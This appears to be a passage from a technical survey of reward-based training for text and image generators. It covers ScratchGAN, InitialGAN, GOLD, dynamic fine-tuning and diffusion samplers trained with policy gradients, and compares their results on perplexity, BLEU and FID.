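Large batches reduce the noise further. Each update uses 512 sentences for the news data and 768 for WikiText-103, which is feasible because the generator supplies its own samples. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so eight times as many sentences cut it by a factor of about 2.8. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added ScratchGAN's components one at a time, the larger batch brought the biggest improvement. The baseline is a moving average of past rewards.

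The discriminator must also avoid memorising the real sentences, because it could then reject every new sentence, even a good one. ScratchGAN uses three standard techniques to counter this. Dropout hides random parts of the discriminator's input, weight decay penalises large parameters, and layer normalisation keeps the discriminator's internal values in a steady range. On Penn Treebank, a much smaller dataset, the discriminator overfitted quickly.

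ScratchGAN does not start entirely from scratch, because part of each word's representation comes from GloVe, a set of word vectors that other researchers had trained on a large body of text. Its networks therefore have information about which words are similar before they generate anything.

### Close on one measure, far behind on another

After training, ScratchGAN was far from random. Its later samples include "We are pleased for the trust and it was incredible", which is recognisably English but not quite grammatical. Its perplexity on held-out news was 154, against 5,725 for a random model and 42 for a likelihood model. The corresponding losses per word are 5.04, 8.65 and 3.74, so training on reward alone achieved almost three quarters of the reduction that likelihood training did. The remaining difference compounds with each word, so at these average losses ScratchGAN gives a real 20-word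 sentence about 200 billion times less probability than the likelihood model does.

ScratchGAN had a slightly better Fréchet embedding distance than the likelihood model on both datasets, and stayed slightly ahead in a temperature sweep. To compute this distance, a separate network turns each sentence into a vector that reflects its meaning. The measure compares the mean and covariance of the vectors for real sentences with those for generated ones, and lower values are better. Across 50 runs with different random seeds, ScratchGAN's distance on the news dataset averaged 0.018 and hardly varied, and no run collapsed. A similar model without ScratchGAN's improvements or any pretraining scored 0.084.

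The likelihood model did better on the other curves of quality against diversity. On BLEU and self-BLEU, ScratchGAN came closer to the likelihood model than earlier adversarial generators had, but still did worse. In Caccia and colleagues' test, which trains a new language model on each generator's output, the likelihood model's samples also appeared more varied.

The measures can disagree this much because they penalise different faults. Perplexity depends on the probability of every word in real text, so a few very poor predictions can raise it sharply. If a model matched the likelihood model on nine words in ten but gave the tenth a probability 440,000 times smaller than the likelihood model did, its perplexity would be 154. Its samples would lack some of the variety in real text, but that might have little effect on a comparison of average sentence vectors.

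Fréchet distance is also insensitive to bad grammar. Ren and Li (2022), in *InitialGAN*, replaced 10 percent of the words in real captions with random ones, and the distance hardly changed. BLEU, by contrast, can miss that a sentence makes little sense as a whole. A simple model that chooses each word based on the previous four produced such sentences on the news data but scored 20.67, almost the same as the 20.73 of real sentences.

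De Masson d'Autume and colleagues selected the version of ScratchGAN with the best Fréchet distance and the likelihood model with the best perplexity, so each model had an advantage on the measure used to select it. The results show that reward alone can train a passable generator of single sentences, but the perplexity suggests that training on reward doesn't capture the distribution as well as likelihood training does.

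### InitialGAN's claim to beat likelihood

Ren and Li found that ScratchGAN no longer beat likelihood training on news text once they removed the GloVe vectors. They built InitialGAN to work without these vectors, starting every parameter from random values, and reported that it was the first text GAN to outperform likelihood training without pretraining.

InitialGAN trains its generator with the discriminator's gradient instead of the policy gradient. The generator outputs a vector for each word rather than a set of probabilities, so the gradient can pass directly back to the generator, as it does in image generation. Randomness comes from dropout, which stays on when the model generates text.

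Ren and Li used inverse BLEU, which scores real sentences against generated ones and so penalises both poor text and a lack of variety.

| Model | Inverse BLEU, image captions | Inverse BLEU, news | Self-BLEU, news (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 35.36 | 20.62 | 20.47 |
| Likelihood | 32.03 | 16.97 | 17.21 |
| ScratchGAN | 30.76 | 17.19 | 19.04 |
| InitialGAN | 33.06 | 17.74 | 23.74 |

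InitialGAN leads by about one point on captions and by less on news. Its news sentences were more alike than real ones, while the likelihood model's were more varied. Sampling from the likelihood model at a slightly lower temperature would make its sentences more alike and might close the gap. Ren and Li did not run a temperature sweep, because InitialGAN has no word probabilities to adjust.

InitialGAN combines adversarial training with a form of likelihood training. A separate network, the aligner, first learns to turn words into vectors and back, partly by predicting hidden words in the training text. This stage maximises the probability of the correct words. The generator then reuses the aligner's final layer.

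Ren and Li name speed as a major limitation. A likelihood-trained transformer can process every position of a real sentence at once, but a generator that trains on its own samples must write them word by word. This makes adversarial training from scratch hard to scale to the huge datasets that language models now depend on.

### What reward adds to a pretrained model

Starting from a likelihood-trained model avoids the random phase but makes it less clear how much the reward contributes. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English translation model with BLEU as the reward, which raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

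A constant reward should have no effect on average. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.9. Nine samples in ten draw that word, and each raises its score by 0.1. The tenth draws another word and lowers the first word's score by 0.9, which cancels the increases. But training rarely samples the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts only the increases occur. The most likely words therefore become even more likely, much as they would at a lower sampling temperature. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

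They also simulated a single next-word choice from 30,715 tokens. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the best token the most likely only if that token started in second place. In the real translation model, when the top-ranked token was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that reward training mostly helps where the pretrained model is already nearly right.

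Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with a wider set of experiments in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. When the reward came from data the model had trained on, gains were small, at most about half a BLEU point. But the reward mattered a great deal when they moved a model to a new domain.

| Training in the new domain | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
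| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU reward | 22.62 |
| The same, with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on reference translations | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training samples several translations of each sentence and shifts probability toward the better ones. The constant reward sharpened the model's predictions more than any other method but improved nothing, so sharpening cannot explain the other gains. Likelihood training still did best when reference translations were available.

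The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues rewarded a model on the kind of data it had already learned from, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found little benefit in that setting. They agree about training from scratch too, where they say all their methods would fail because a random model never produces a translation with a reward above zero.

### Flat and peaked starting points

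*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, October 2025) compares REINFORCE with likelihood training in a small experiment, using a policy that makes a single choice among 50 actions, two of which are correct. From a nearly flat distribution, both methods raised the probability of both correct actions, but the likelihood step was far larger. From a peaked distribution, likelihood training increased the probability of the less likely correct action more, and after ten updates the two were equally probable. REINFORCE favoured the correct action that was already more likely.

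To see why, suppose a model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A and C are both correct. REINFORCE gives their scores an expected gradient of (+0.18, −0.21, +0.03), which raises A's score six times as strongly as C's. Likelihood training on one example each of A and C gives (−0.2, −0.6, +0.8), which lowers A's score and raises C's. Producing A every time would earn the maximum reward, so favoring A is a mistake only if the aim is to reproduce the variety in the data.

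Nguyen and colleagues also penalised a wrong action. When training started from the peaked distribution, most of the probability that action lost went to the most likely action, whether or not that one was correct. Likelihood pretraining therefore makes rewards frequent enough to learn from, but the peaked distribution it produces steers later reward training toward outputs that were already likely.

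### Random weights since 2025

No language model trained from random weights on reward alone seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest attempts all start with likelihood training, and their rewards measure success at a task rather than resemblance to real text.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trained models from random weights on next-word prediction for several passes through the data, then alternated that training with a game that rewarded useful summaries. In four runs the reward never rose, and the models soon produced nonsense. *ZeroHero* (2026) trains agents with up to 50 million parameters from random weights, but the agents first learn by cross-entropy to imitate a larger model's successful attempts.

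*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats every stage of training as likelihood training on a changing mixture of data, including the model's own correct answers. The paper's 124-million-parameter model still trains on billions of tokens of text before its own answers are added to the mixture.

The likelihood stage can be short. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started with a one-billion-parameter model trained on only 4 billion tokens of text and rewarded it for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model's success rate rose from about 2 to about 18 percent, but some runs that started this early did not improve at all. In chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found only limited gains when reward training began from a weakly pretrained model, but the best share of computing to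 use for pretraining tended to fall as the total grew.

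## GOLD: reward learning from fixed demonstrations

SeqGAN and ScratchGAN must generate new text throughout training, which is slow and produces noisy rewards. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He (2020) introduced GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), which keeps the reward but learns only from the human-written outputs in a fixed dataset. It is off-policy because people, not the current model, chose the words. The ICLR Blog Track post *An Understanding of Learning from Demonstrations for Neural Text Generation* (2022) argues that this approach suits text, where exploration mostly finds bad sentences and the transition rule is already known.

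### From importance weights to a single probability

The policy gradient is an average over the model's own samples. Importance sampling estimates that average from someone else's samples by multiplying each one by the ratio of the two probabilities. If $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, meaning the people who wrote the demonstrations, and $\hat Q_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ onward, then

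$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\hat Q_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big],\qquad w_t=\prod_{t'\le t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t'}\mid y_{<t'})}{\pi_b(y_{t'}\mid y_{<t'})}.$$

The product is hard to use. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 where people give it 0.8, the weight after 20 tokens is about 0.00008. Pang and He keep only the ratio for the current token, which introduces bias but reduces the noise. The denominator is also unknown, so they assume that every demonstration is equally likely and treat the denominator as a constant. This leaves the model's own probability for the demonstrated token as the weight, $w_t\approx\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$.

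The ICLR Blog Track post points out that nobody had analysed how the second assumption affects bias and variance. The three-output example shows that it changes what the model learns. The data probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With exact weights of 1.2, 1 and 0.5, a constant reward gives an average gradient of zero. With GOLD's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient is (+0.054, −0.033, −0.021), the same as for the fixed reward $p^*$. This holds in general, because

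$$\sum_x p^*(x)\,\pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x)=\nabla\sum_x p^*(x)\,\pi_\theta(x).$$

The assumption makes a token's frequency in the data its reward. A sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would always choose the most common continuation.

### Three rewards

GOLD has three versions. One of them, GOLD-δ, gives a reward of 1 for completing a demonstration and 0 for anything else. Since training uses only demonstrations, every token gets the same return, apart from any discounting.

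The other two versions score each token with a frozen model, $p_{\text{MLE}}$, trained by likelihood on the same data. GOLD-p adds up the log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so one improbable word can give the whole passage a low score. GOLD-s adds up the probabilities, so one such word matters less. Both scores are meant to approximate how likely a person would be to write the text, which was also Huszár's measure of naturalness, but neither includes the entropy term he added for diversity. GOLD-p also needs a baseline because log-probabilities are never positive, and without one the update would lower the probability of every demonstrated token.

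Four precautions keep training stable:

- Training starts from the likelihood solution, because a random model would give every demonstrated token a weight close to zero.
- A separate copy of the policy supplies the weights, and training synchronises it with the current policy only periodically.
- Lower bounds stop very small probabilities from producing extreme values.
- The return for each token leaves out rewards more than five steps ahead.

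### Which words get the largest push

Suppose the dataset contains the two-token sentence "She sneezed", and the model gives "She" a probability of 0.5 and "sneezed" a probability of 0.01. The table shows how strongly each method raises the score of the demonstrated token, assuming no discounting and $p_{\text{MLE}}$ equal to the current model.

| | She | sneezed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.5 | 0.01 |
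| Likelihood | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| GOLD-δ | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| GOLD-s | 0.13 | 0.0001 |

Likelihood training pushes twice as hard on "sneezed" as on "She", while GOLD-δ pushes about 1/25 as hard on "sneezed" as on "She". GOLD-δ's push is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the word, so it is strongest at one half and fades as $p$ nears 0 or 1.

This makes GOLD robust to noise. If the dataset contained the typo "snezeed", likelihood training would adjust the model strongly to fit it, while GOLD would adjust the model very little. But GOLD also gives little weight to correct words that are merely uncommon, such as "sneezed". The model improves on what it already does fairly well and covers less of the rest of the data.

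### Better outputs, worse perplexity

Pang and He tested GOLD on summarisation, question generation and translation. It did better than likelihood training, and better than policy-gradient training on the model's own samples, in both automatic scores and human judgments. Its perplexity on reference text was worse than the likelihood model's. GOLD gives little weight to words that the model predicts poorly, and, as with ScratchGAN, a few very poor predictions are enough to raise perplexity.

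*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) independently tested GOLD-δ alongside its own method, TaiLr. In the table, ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary, and Mauve measures how closely generated text as a whole resembles human text. Higher is better in every row.

| Task and measure | Likelihood | GOLD-δ | TaiLr |
|---|---|---|---|
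| German–English translation, BLEU | 34.27 | 34.68 | 35.05 |
| Summarisation, ROUGE-L | 35.70 | 35.79 | 36.24 |
| Stories, distinct four-word sequences (%) | 84.28 | 46.98 | 85.56 |
| Stories, Mauve | 56.42 | 15.44 | 64.64 |

GOLD-δ improved slightly on translation and summarisation, where the source text narrows the choice of good outputs. Its outputs became far less varied when it wrote stories from a title, a task where almost any continuation is possible. All the story models used the same sampling settings, and a higher temperature might have restored some of GOLD-δ's variety.

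TaiLr multiplies each token's likelihood gradient by $p/(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives GOLD-δ's weight, and $\gamma=0$ gives plain likelihood. The best value was about 0.1 for translation but about 0.00001 for stories, a more open-ended task. At 0.00001, a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps 99.9 percent of its likelihood gradient, so the best objective for stories was almost pure likelihood and discounted only extremely improbable tokens.

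GOLD suits tasks with many right answers when one of them is enough. The largest example is *AlphaCode*, a system for programming contests. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), likelihood training spreads probability over every known solution to a problem, while a contestant needs only one that works. AlphaCode's developers therefore fine-tuned models of up to 41 billion parameters with a variant of GOLD. They sampled at a temperature of 0.25 with GOLD and 0.12 without it, which is consistent with GOLD having already sharpened the model's distribution, so that sampling had to sharpen it less.

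Pang and He also present GOLD as a remedy for exposure bias, but the case for this is indirect because the model still trains on real prefixes. The full importance weight would have given more weight to prefixes that the model is likely to produce, but the single-token version drops that factor. There is some evidence that down-weighting improbable words helps anyway. On synthetic captions, Ji and colleagues attributed 40.1 percent excess error to the model's own prefixes after likelihood training and 8.6 percent after TaiLr. This may be because a model that rarely samples odd words produces fewer odd prefixes.

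### The hidden reward in cross-entropy

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives GOLD's weight starting from supervised fine-tuning. It rewrites supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient in which the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$ for the reference answer $y^*$ and zero for any other answer. In the example above, "sneezed" would get a reward of 100. This is the $p^*/p_\theta$ identity for a single example, and *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation.

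Wu and colleagues blame this reward for unstable training and poor generalisation. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying the loss for each token by the token's probability, so that every demonstrated token earns 1:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the update treats the weight as a constant. They criticise GOLD for relying on an unknown demonstration distribution and the equal-likelihood assumption, but the resulting weight is the same as GOLD-δ's. DFT does without the lagging copy and the lower bounds, and it starts from a general pretrained model, whereas GOLD starts from one that has already learned the task by likelihood.

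DFT's diagnosis is weaker than its method. As in the three-output example, a very large reward causes trouble only when the model has to sample the rare output itself. Supervised training takes "sneezed" from the dataset, so the push on its score can never exceed 1. DFT's real effect is to change which tokens dominate training.

That effect can be large. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five benchmarks in the two mathematics rows.

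| Model and test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval programming test | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Natural Questions, factual knowledge | 31.24 | 36.62 | 30.14 |

The failure on factual questions follows from the weighting. DFT barely trains on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and a fact the model hasn't learned consists of such tokens.

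Noise in the demonstrations can't fully explain the gains. In another test, the small Qwen model trained on its own solutions after a checker removed the wrong ones. Likelihood training on these solutions reached 23.97 percent and DFT reached 35.43 percent. Sharpening probably accounts for part of the difference, because the mathematics tests used a sampling temperature of 1.0, at which a more peaked model samples fewer unlikely tokens. The temperature objection to SeqGAN therefore applies here too.

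The derivation is for whole answers, but weighting by the probability of the whole answer left accuracy at 15.75 percent, no better than before training. Those probabilities are so small that they leave almost no training signal. Only the token-by-token approximation, which GOLD also uses, works.

Other groups have reported mixed results with DFT. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), DFT scored 10.73 on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 11.25 for the model before fine-tuning. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 66.10 to 54.53. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a DFT model moves steadily further from its starting point during training. The weighting encourages this because a token gains weight as it becomes more probable.

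DFT shifts weight in the opposite direction from MaxRL, yet gains in mathematics have been reported for both. MaxRL reweights whole questions, whereas DFT reduces the weight of single tokens, many of which are improbable only because the reference phrased a step differently than the model would. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let".

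### Shaping the reward during pretraining

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, start from the same hidden reward but apply it to pretraining, to find out what kind of model gains most from later reinforcement learning. They replace $1/\pi$ with

$$\left(\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^{(1-\pi)^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. A negative $\beta$ raises the reward for the correct token and makes the model more peaked, while a positive $\beta$ keeps it flatter. Multiplying the reward by $\pi$ converts it to a weight on the likelihood gradient, which can be compared with the other methods.

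| Probability of the correct token | GOLD-δ and DFT | TaiLr, $\gamma=0.1$ | $\beta=-0.25$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.93 |

The changes are mild, and even the "precise" setting trains fully on improbable tokens. This is probably why perplexity ended at similar values in every setting, unlike with GOLD.

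The models trained on 500 billion tokens, then on 100 billion more with a larger share of reasoning text. Finally, they trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The table shows their average single-attempt accuracy after this final stage.

| Model size (parameters) | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=-0.25$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 20.49 | 21.34 | 21.37 |
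| 10 billion | 14.37 | 16.18 | 14.49 |
| 20 billion | 34.79 | 36.06 | 32.41 |

The peaked setting beat cross-entropy at all three sizes, although flatter models are commonly thought to explore better. Penalising wrong tokens outside the model's top 100 helped about as much, with scores of 21.25, 16.50 and 36.02. But the gains are only one or two points, which might come from differences between pretraining runs, and at 4 billion parameters the flat setting did as well as the peaked one. The peaked models did not clearly lose coverage. With 64 attempts per problem, accuracy went from 50.99 to 50.43 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 47.52 to 50.75 percent for the 10-billion one.

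### Reinforcement learning or reweighted likelihood?

GOLD and DFT are arguably reinforcement learning because of their objective. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) has the model sample several candidates for each token of a reference answer and rewards those that match. The share of matches is, on average, the model's probability for the correct token, so if wrong guesses get no reward, the expected update is exactly DFT's. DFT is therefore a one-step policy gradient without the sampling noise. As is typical of reward training, its optimum favours the most common continuation instead of reproducing the distribution of continuations. GOLD-p and GOLD-s go further and pass rewards for later tokens back to earlier ones.

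The argument for viewing the method as reweighted likelihood is that every target word and the prefix before it come from the dataset. The model gets no credit for a better synonym it would have written, and no reward ever leads it to an answer that the demonstrations lack. Wu and colleagues themselves call the reinforcement-learning account "solely" a theoretical lens, and they implement DFT by changing one line of ordinary supervised training.

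Both descriptions are accurate, but the second better indicates what these methods can do. Changing the weights on the demonstrations can make a model concentrate on what it already does well, but it gives no information about the text the model would write by itself. To get that information, the model has to generate text during training. It does so in RARO and RAL, which also learn from demonstrations but use a language model to judge new answers against them.

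## Diffusion image samplers trained as policies

GOLD learned from text, which shows every step taken to produce it, while SPIRAL had only finished images. A diffusion model also learns from finished images, but its training creates the missing steps by adding noise to them. The model can therefore be trained by likelihood, so the argument for using a reward depends on whether it improves the speed and quality of generation.

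### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts with pure random noise, $x_T$, and removes a little of it at a time until it reaches a clean image, $x_0$. The classic version, DDPM, takes 1,000 steps. At each step, a network uses the current image and the step number to predict the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler then adds a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise to that mean.

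Training works backwards from real images. It adds noise to a real image up to a random step $t$, and the network learns to predict the slightly cleaner version. The loss has one forward KL term for each step:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the step back toward the real image $x_0$, which has an exact formula, and $p_\theta$ is the model's step. Both are Gaussian, so when their variances are fixed, each term reduces to the squared distance between their means. The sum of these terms comes from a bound on the negative log-likelihood, so minimizing it is an approximate form of maximum likelihood.

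Each step has its own target, so it can be trained without running the other 999. But the model never generates a complete image during training, and the loss doesn't measure one. Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe this as behavioural cloning in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*. Behavioural cloning copies an expert's action in each situation and, like teacher forcing, becomes unreliable in situations the expert never reached.

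The weakness matters most when users want fewer steps. Suppose an image is a single pixel, black (0) or white (1) equally often, and the model must go from pure noise to the image in one step. The noise carries no information about the colour, so the prediction with the lowest loss is 0.5, a grey that never occurs in the data. A model that turned positive noise white and negative noise black would reproduce the data distribution exactly. The usual loss would penalise that model because the target is the other colour half the time, but a reward that depends only on the final images would not.

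### Denoising as a decision process

The state is the noisy image and its step number. The action is the next, less noisy image, which becomes the new state. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the reward is zero until the final image.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, point out a practical advantage of this view. The probability of the final image is intractable, since many paths lead to it, but each step is Gaussian and has an exact log-probability:

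$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant},$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\sigma_t$ the size of the added noise. The policy gradient needs nothing else. If the network predicts 0.40 for a pixel and the sampler draws 0.43, the update moves the prediction toward 0.43 when the final image scores above the baseline, and away from it when the image scores below.

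### Shortcut fine-tuning

Fan and Lee (2023) used this process in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning* to train samplers that take only 10 steps. To their knowledge, they were the first to train diffusion models with reinforcement learning. Their reward comes from a critic that compares generated images with real ones, and it does not measure beauty or agreement with a prompt.

The critic measures an integral probability metric, or IPM. A critic $f$ assigns a number to every image, and the IPM is the largest difference in average score that any critic in an allowed set $\mathcal F$ can produce:

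$$\Phi(p_\theta,p_{\text{data}})=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]\Big)$$

The set of critics must include the negative of every critic in it. In the three-output example, the probabilities of A, B and C were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the data and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the model. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, the best critic gives A a score of +1 and C a score of −1, and the IPM is 0.2. If the limit is instead on how steeply the critic's scores can change, the IPM is the Wasserstein distance, which SPIRAL's discriminator estimated. If critics must be weighted sums of fixed features, the IPM compares the average features of the data and the model. Energy-based fine-tuning uses the same idea for text.

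Fan and Lee prove that the gradient of the IPM is a policy gradient. If $f^*$ is the best critic for the current model, then, under continuity assumptions,

$$\nabla_\theta\Phi=\mathbb{E}\Big[f^*(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\Big].$$

Changing the model also changes the best critic $f^*$, but this adds nothing to the gradient because $f^*$ already maximises the difference, so a tiny change in it has no first-order effect. The remaining term follows from the identity behind REINFORCE. Descending the IPM is therefore the same as a policy-gradient update with $-f^*$ as the reward.

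The result is exact only when the critic is optimal for the current parameters. Fan and Lee also prove that the IPM after an update is at most the difference under the old critic plus a penalty proportional to how far the parameters have moved, so several small updates with one critic can still be safe. On handwritten digits, five updates per critic with a suitable limit on their size gave better images than one update, but a very tight limit removed the benefit.

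The image experiments began with pretrained 1,000-step models and a 10-step schedule from an earlier method, FastDPM. Training then repeated three stages:

1. The sampler generates images and stores each step in a buffer.
2. The critic learns to separate generated images from real ones. A second network learns to predict the final score from each noisy image, which provides a baseline. The critic also pays a penalty when the baseline predicts badly, and this discourages abrupt changes in its scores.
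3. The sampler receives ten policy-gradient updates on random steps from the buffer.

The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the image counterpart of the Fréchet distance used for ScratchGAN. Lower values are better. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Sampler | Steps | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DDPM | 1,000 | 3.03 | 3.26 |
| DDPM with steps skipped | 10 | 34.76 | 36.69 |
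| FastDPM, the starting point | 10 | 29.43 | 28.98 |
| SN-DDPM, the best earlier sampler tested that adds noise at each step | 10 | 16.33 | 20.60 |
| Shortcut fine-tuning | 10 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

On these figures, the 10-step sampler beats the full-length one while using a hundredth of the steps. It also beats DPM-solver, an earlier sampler that adds no noise between steps and scored 4.70 on CIFAR-10 with 10 steps. The CIFAR-10 training took about six hours on four consumer graphics cards.

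Yoon and colleagues later reported a less favourable result for shortcut fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Starting from the same checkpoint as their own method, it reached an FID of 4.82, against 3.21 for the 1,000-step model. The two papers' figures for the full-length model are close, so a difference in how they compute FID probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. Reward training still lowered the 10-step sampler's FID from 35.85 to 4.82, but it is uncertain whether the fine-tuned sampler is better than the full-length one. It doesn't seem to have lost variety. Its recall, which estimates how much of the real images' variety the samples cover, was 0.606, against 0.57 for the full-length sampler.

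Yoon and colleagues' method, DxMI, adds the entropy term that the IPM lacks. It learns an estimate of the log-density of real images and rewards samples for high estimated density and for variety, which amounts to minimising a reverse KL. It replaces the policy gradient with a value network that predicts the eventual cost from a partly denoised image, so the gradient passes through only one denoising step. DxMI scored 3.19 with 10 steps, or 3.77 without the entropy term. But it scored 5.18, worse than shortcut fine-tuning, without a fixed cost that makes the value fall steadily from step to step, so its advantage depends on this engineering detail as well as on the objective.

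### Learning the sampler's settings

Shortcut fine-tuning changes the denoising network. Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave it fixed and train a separate, smaller policy to choose how the sampler uses it. The action is no longer the next image but one of 4 to 20 settings at each step. They tested three controls:

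- **Guidance** exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without a class label, which usually makes images more typical but less varied.
- **Noise injection** adds fresh noise before a denoising step.
- **Renoising** sends the image back to one of four noisier levels for another attempt.

Nobody has recorded the correct setting for each image and step, so likelihood training has no targets to train on, as with SPIRAL's brushstrokes. But adding noise to real photographs provides examples of what images should look like at every noise level. A discriminator learns to distinguish these noisy photographs from the sampler's intermediate images, and $D/(1-D)$ again estimates the ratio of their densities.

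The policy's reward is a function of that ratio, summed over the current and later steps. Bourdrez and colleagues derive the function for a family of divergences. For forward KL, it is the ratio itself, the same reward that reproduces the likelihood gradient. For reverse KL, it is the ratio's logarithm, apart from a constant. The discriminator's ratio serves as the reward function, although they describe the method as having no explicit one. The ratio changes as the policy changes, and PPO-style clipping keeps each update small.

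The table compares FID for hand-chosen settings and learned policies. Renoising changes the amount of computation, so the number of network evaluations per image appears in brackets.

| Dataset and control | Hand-chosen | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, guidance | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.38 |
| CIFAR-10, noise injection | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10, renoising | 3.42 (17) | 3.18 (18) | 3.21 (31) |
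| FFHQ faces, guidance | 3.11 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| FFHQ faces, noise injection | 2.56 | 2.53 | 2.49 |
| FFHQ faces, renoising | 2.60 (59) | 3.04 (87) | 3.07 (68) |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, noise injection | 2.12 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, renoising | 3.01 (350) | 2.96 (52) | 2.92 (52) |
| ImageNet at 512 × 512, guidance | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.80 |

The forward-KL policies came within 0.1 of the hand-chosen settings, except for renoising on the two smaller datasets, so the method mostly matches careful tuning. Combining the separately trained guidance and noise policies gave a clearer gain on CIFAR-10, lowering FID to 1.75. The large saving in evaluations on ImageNet is less impressive because the baseline is weak. Yoon and colleagues list an FID of 2.44 for the same family of models with 79 evaluations.

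As theory predicts, forward KL gave higher recall than reverse KL on CIFAR-10 with guidance (71.9 versus 70.6 percent), and reverse KL gave higher precision, the share of generated images that look realistic (81.2 versus 79.8 percent).

The main practical benefit is that searching for settings takes less computation. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, training the policy took 161 exaFLOPs (units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), whereas trying every combination of three settings with eight values each would take 2,869, about 18 times as many, though a coarse search over two settings with five values each would take only 140. Running the policy adds 16 percent to the arithmetic for each ImageNet image, but in a test on single images, each network evaluation took 57 percent longer.

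Whether the policy needs the image as input is less certain. With forward KL, a guidance policy that received only the noise level scored 2.26 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.02 for one that also received the image. With reverse KL, the order reversed, with the noise-only policy scoring 2.25 and the other 2.38.

Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, uses the same decision process as shortcut fine-tuning but maximises a chosen score for a property such as small file size, predicted aesthetic quality or agreement with the prompt. Both Fan and Lee's method and that of Bourdrez and colleagues reward only resemblance to the data.

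A method can also combine the two aims. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains a text-to-image model with GRPO against a discriminator, but uses selected high-quality images as the real examples. It retrains the discriminator whenever generated images score higher on average than the reference images, which it treats as a sign that the generator is exploiting the reward.

### Distillation and direct backpropagation

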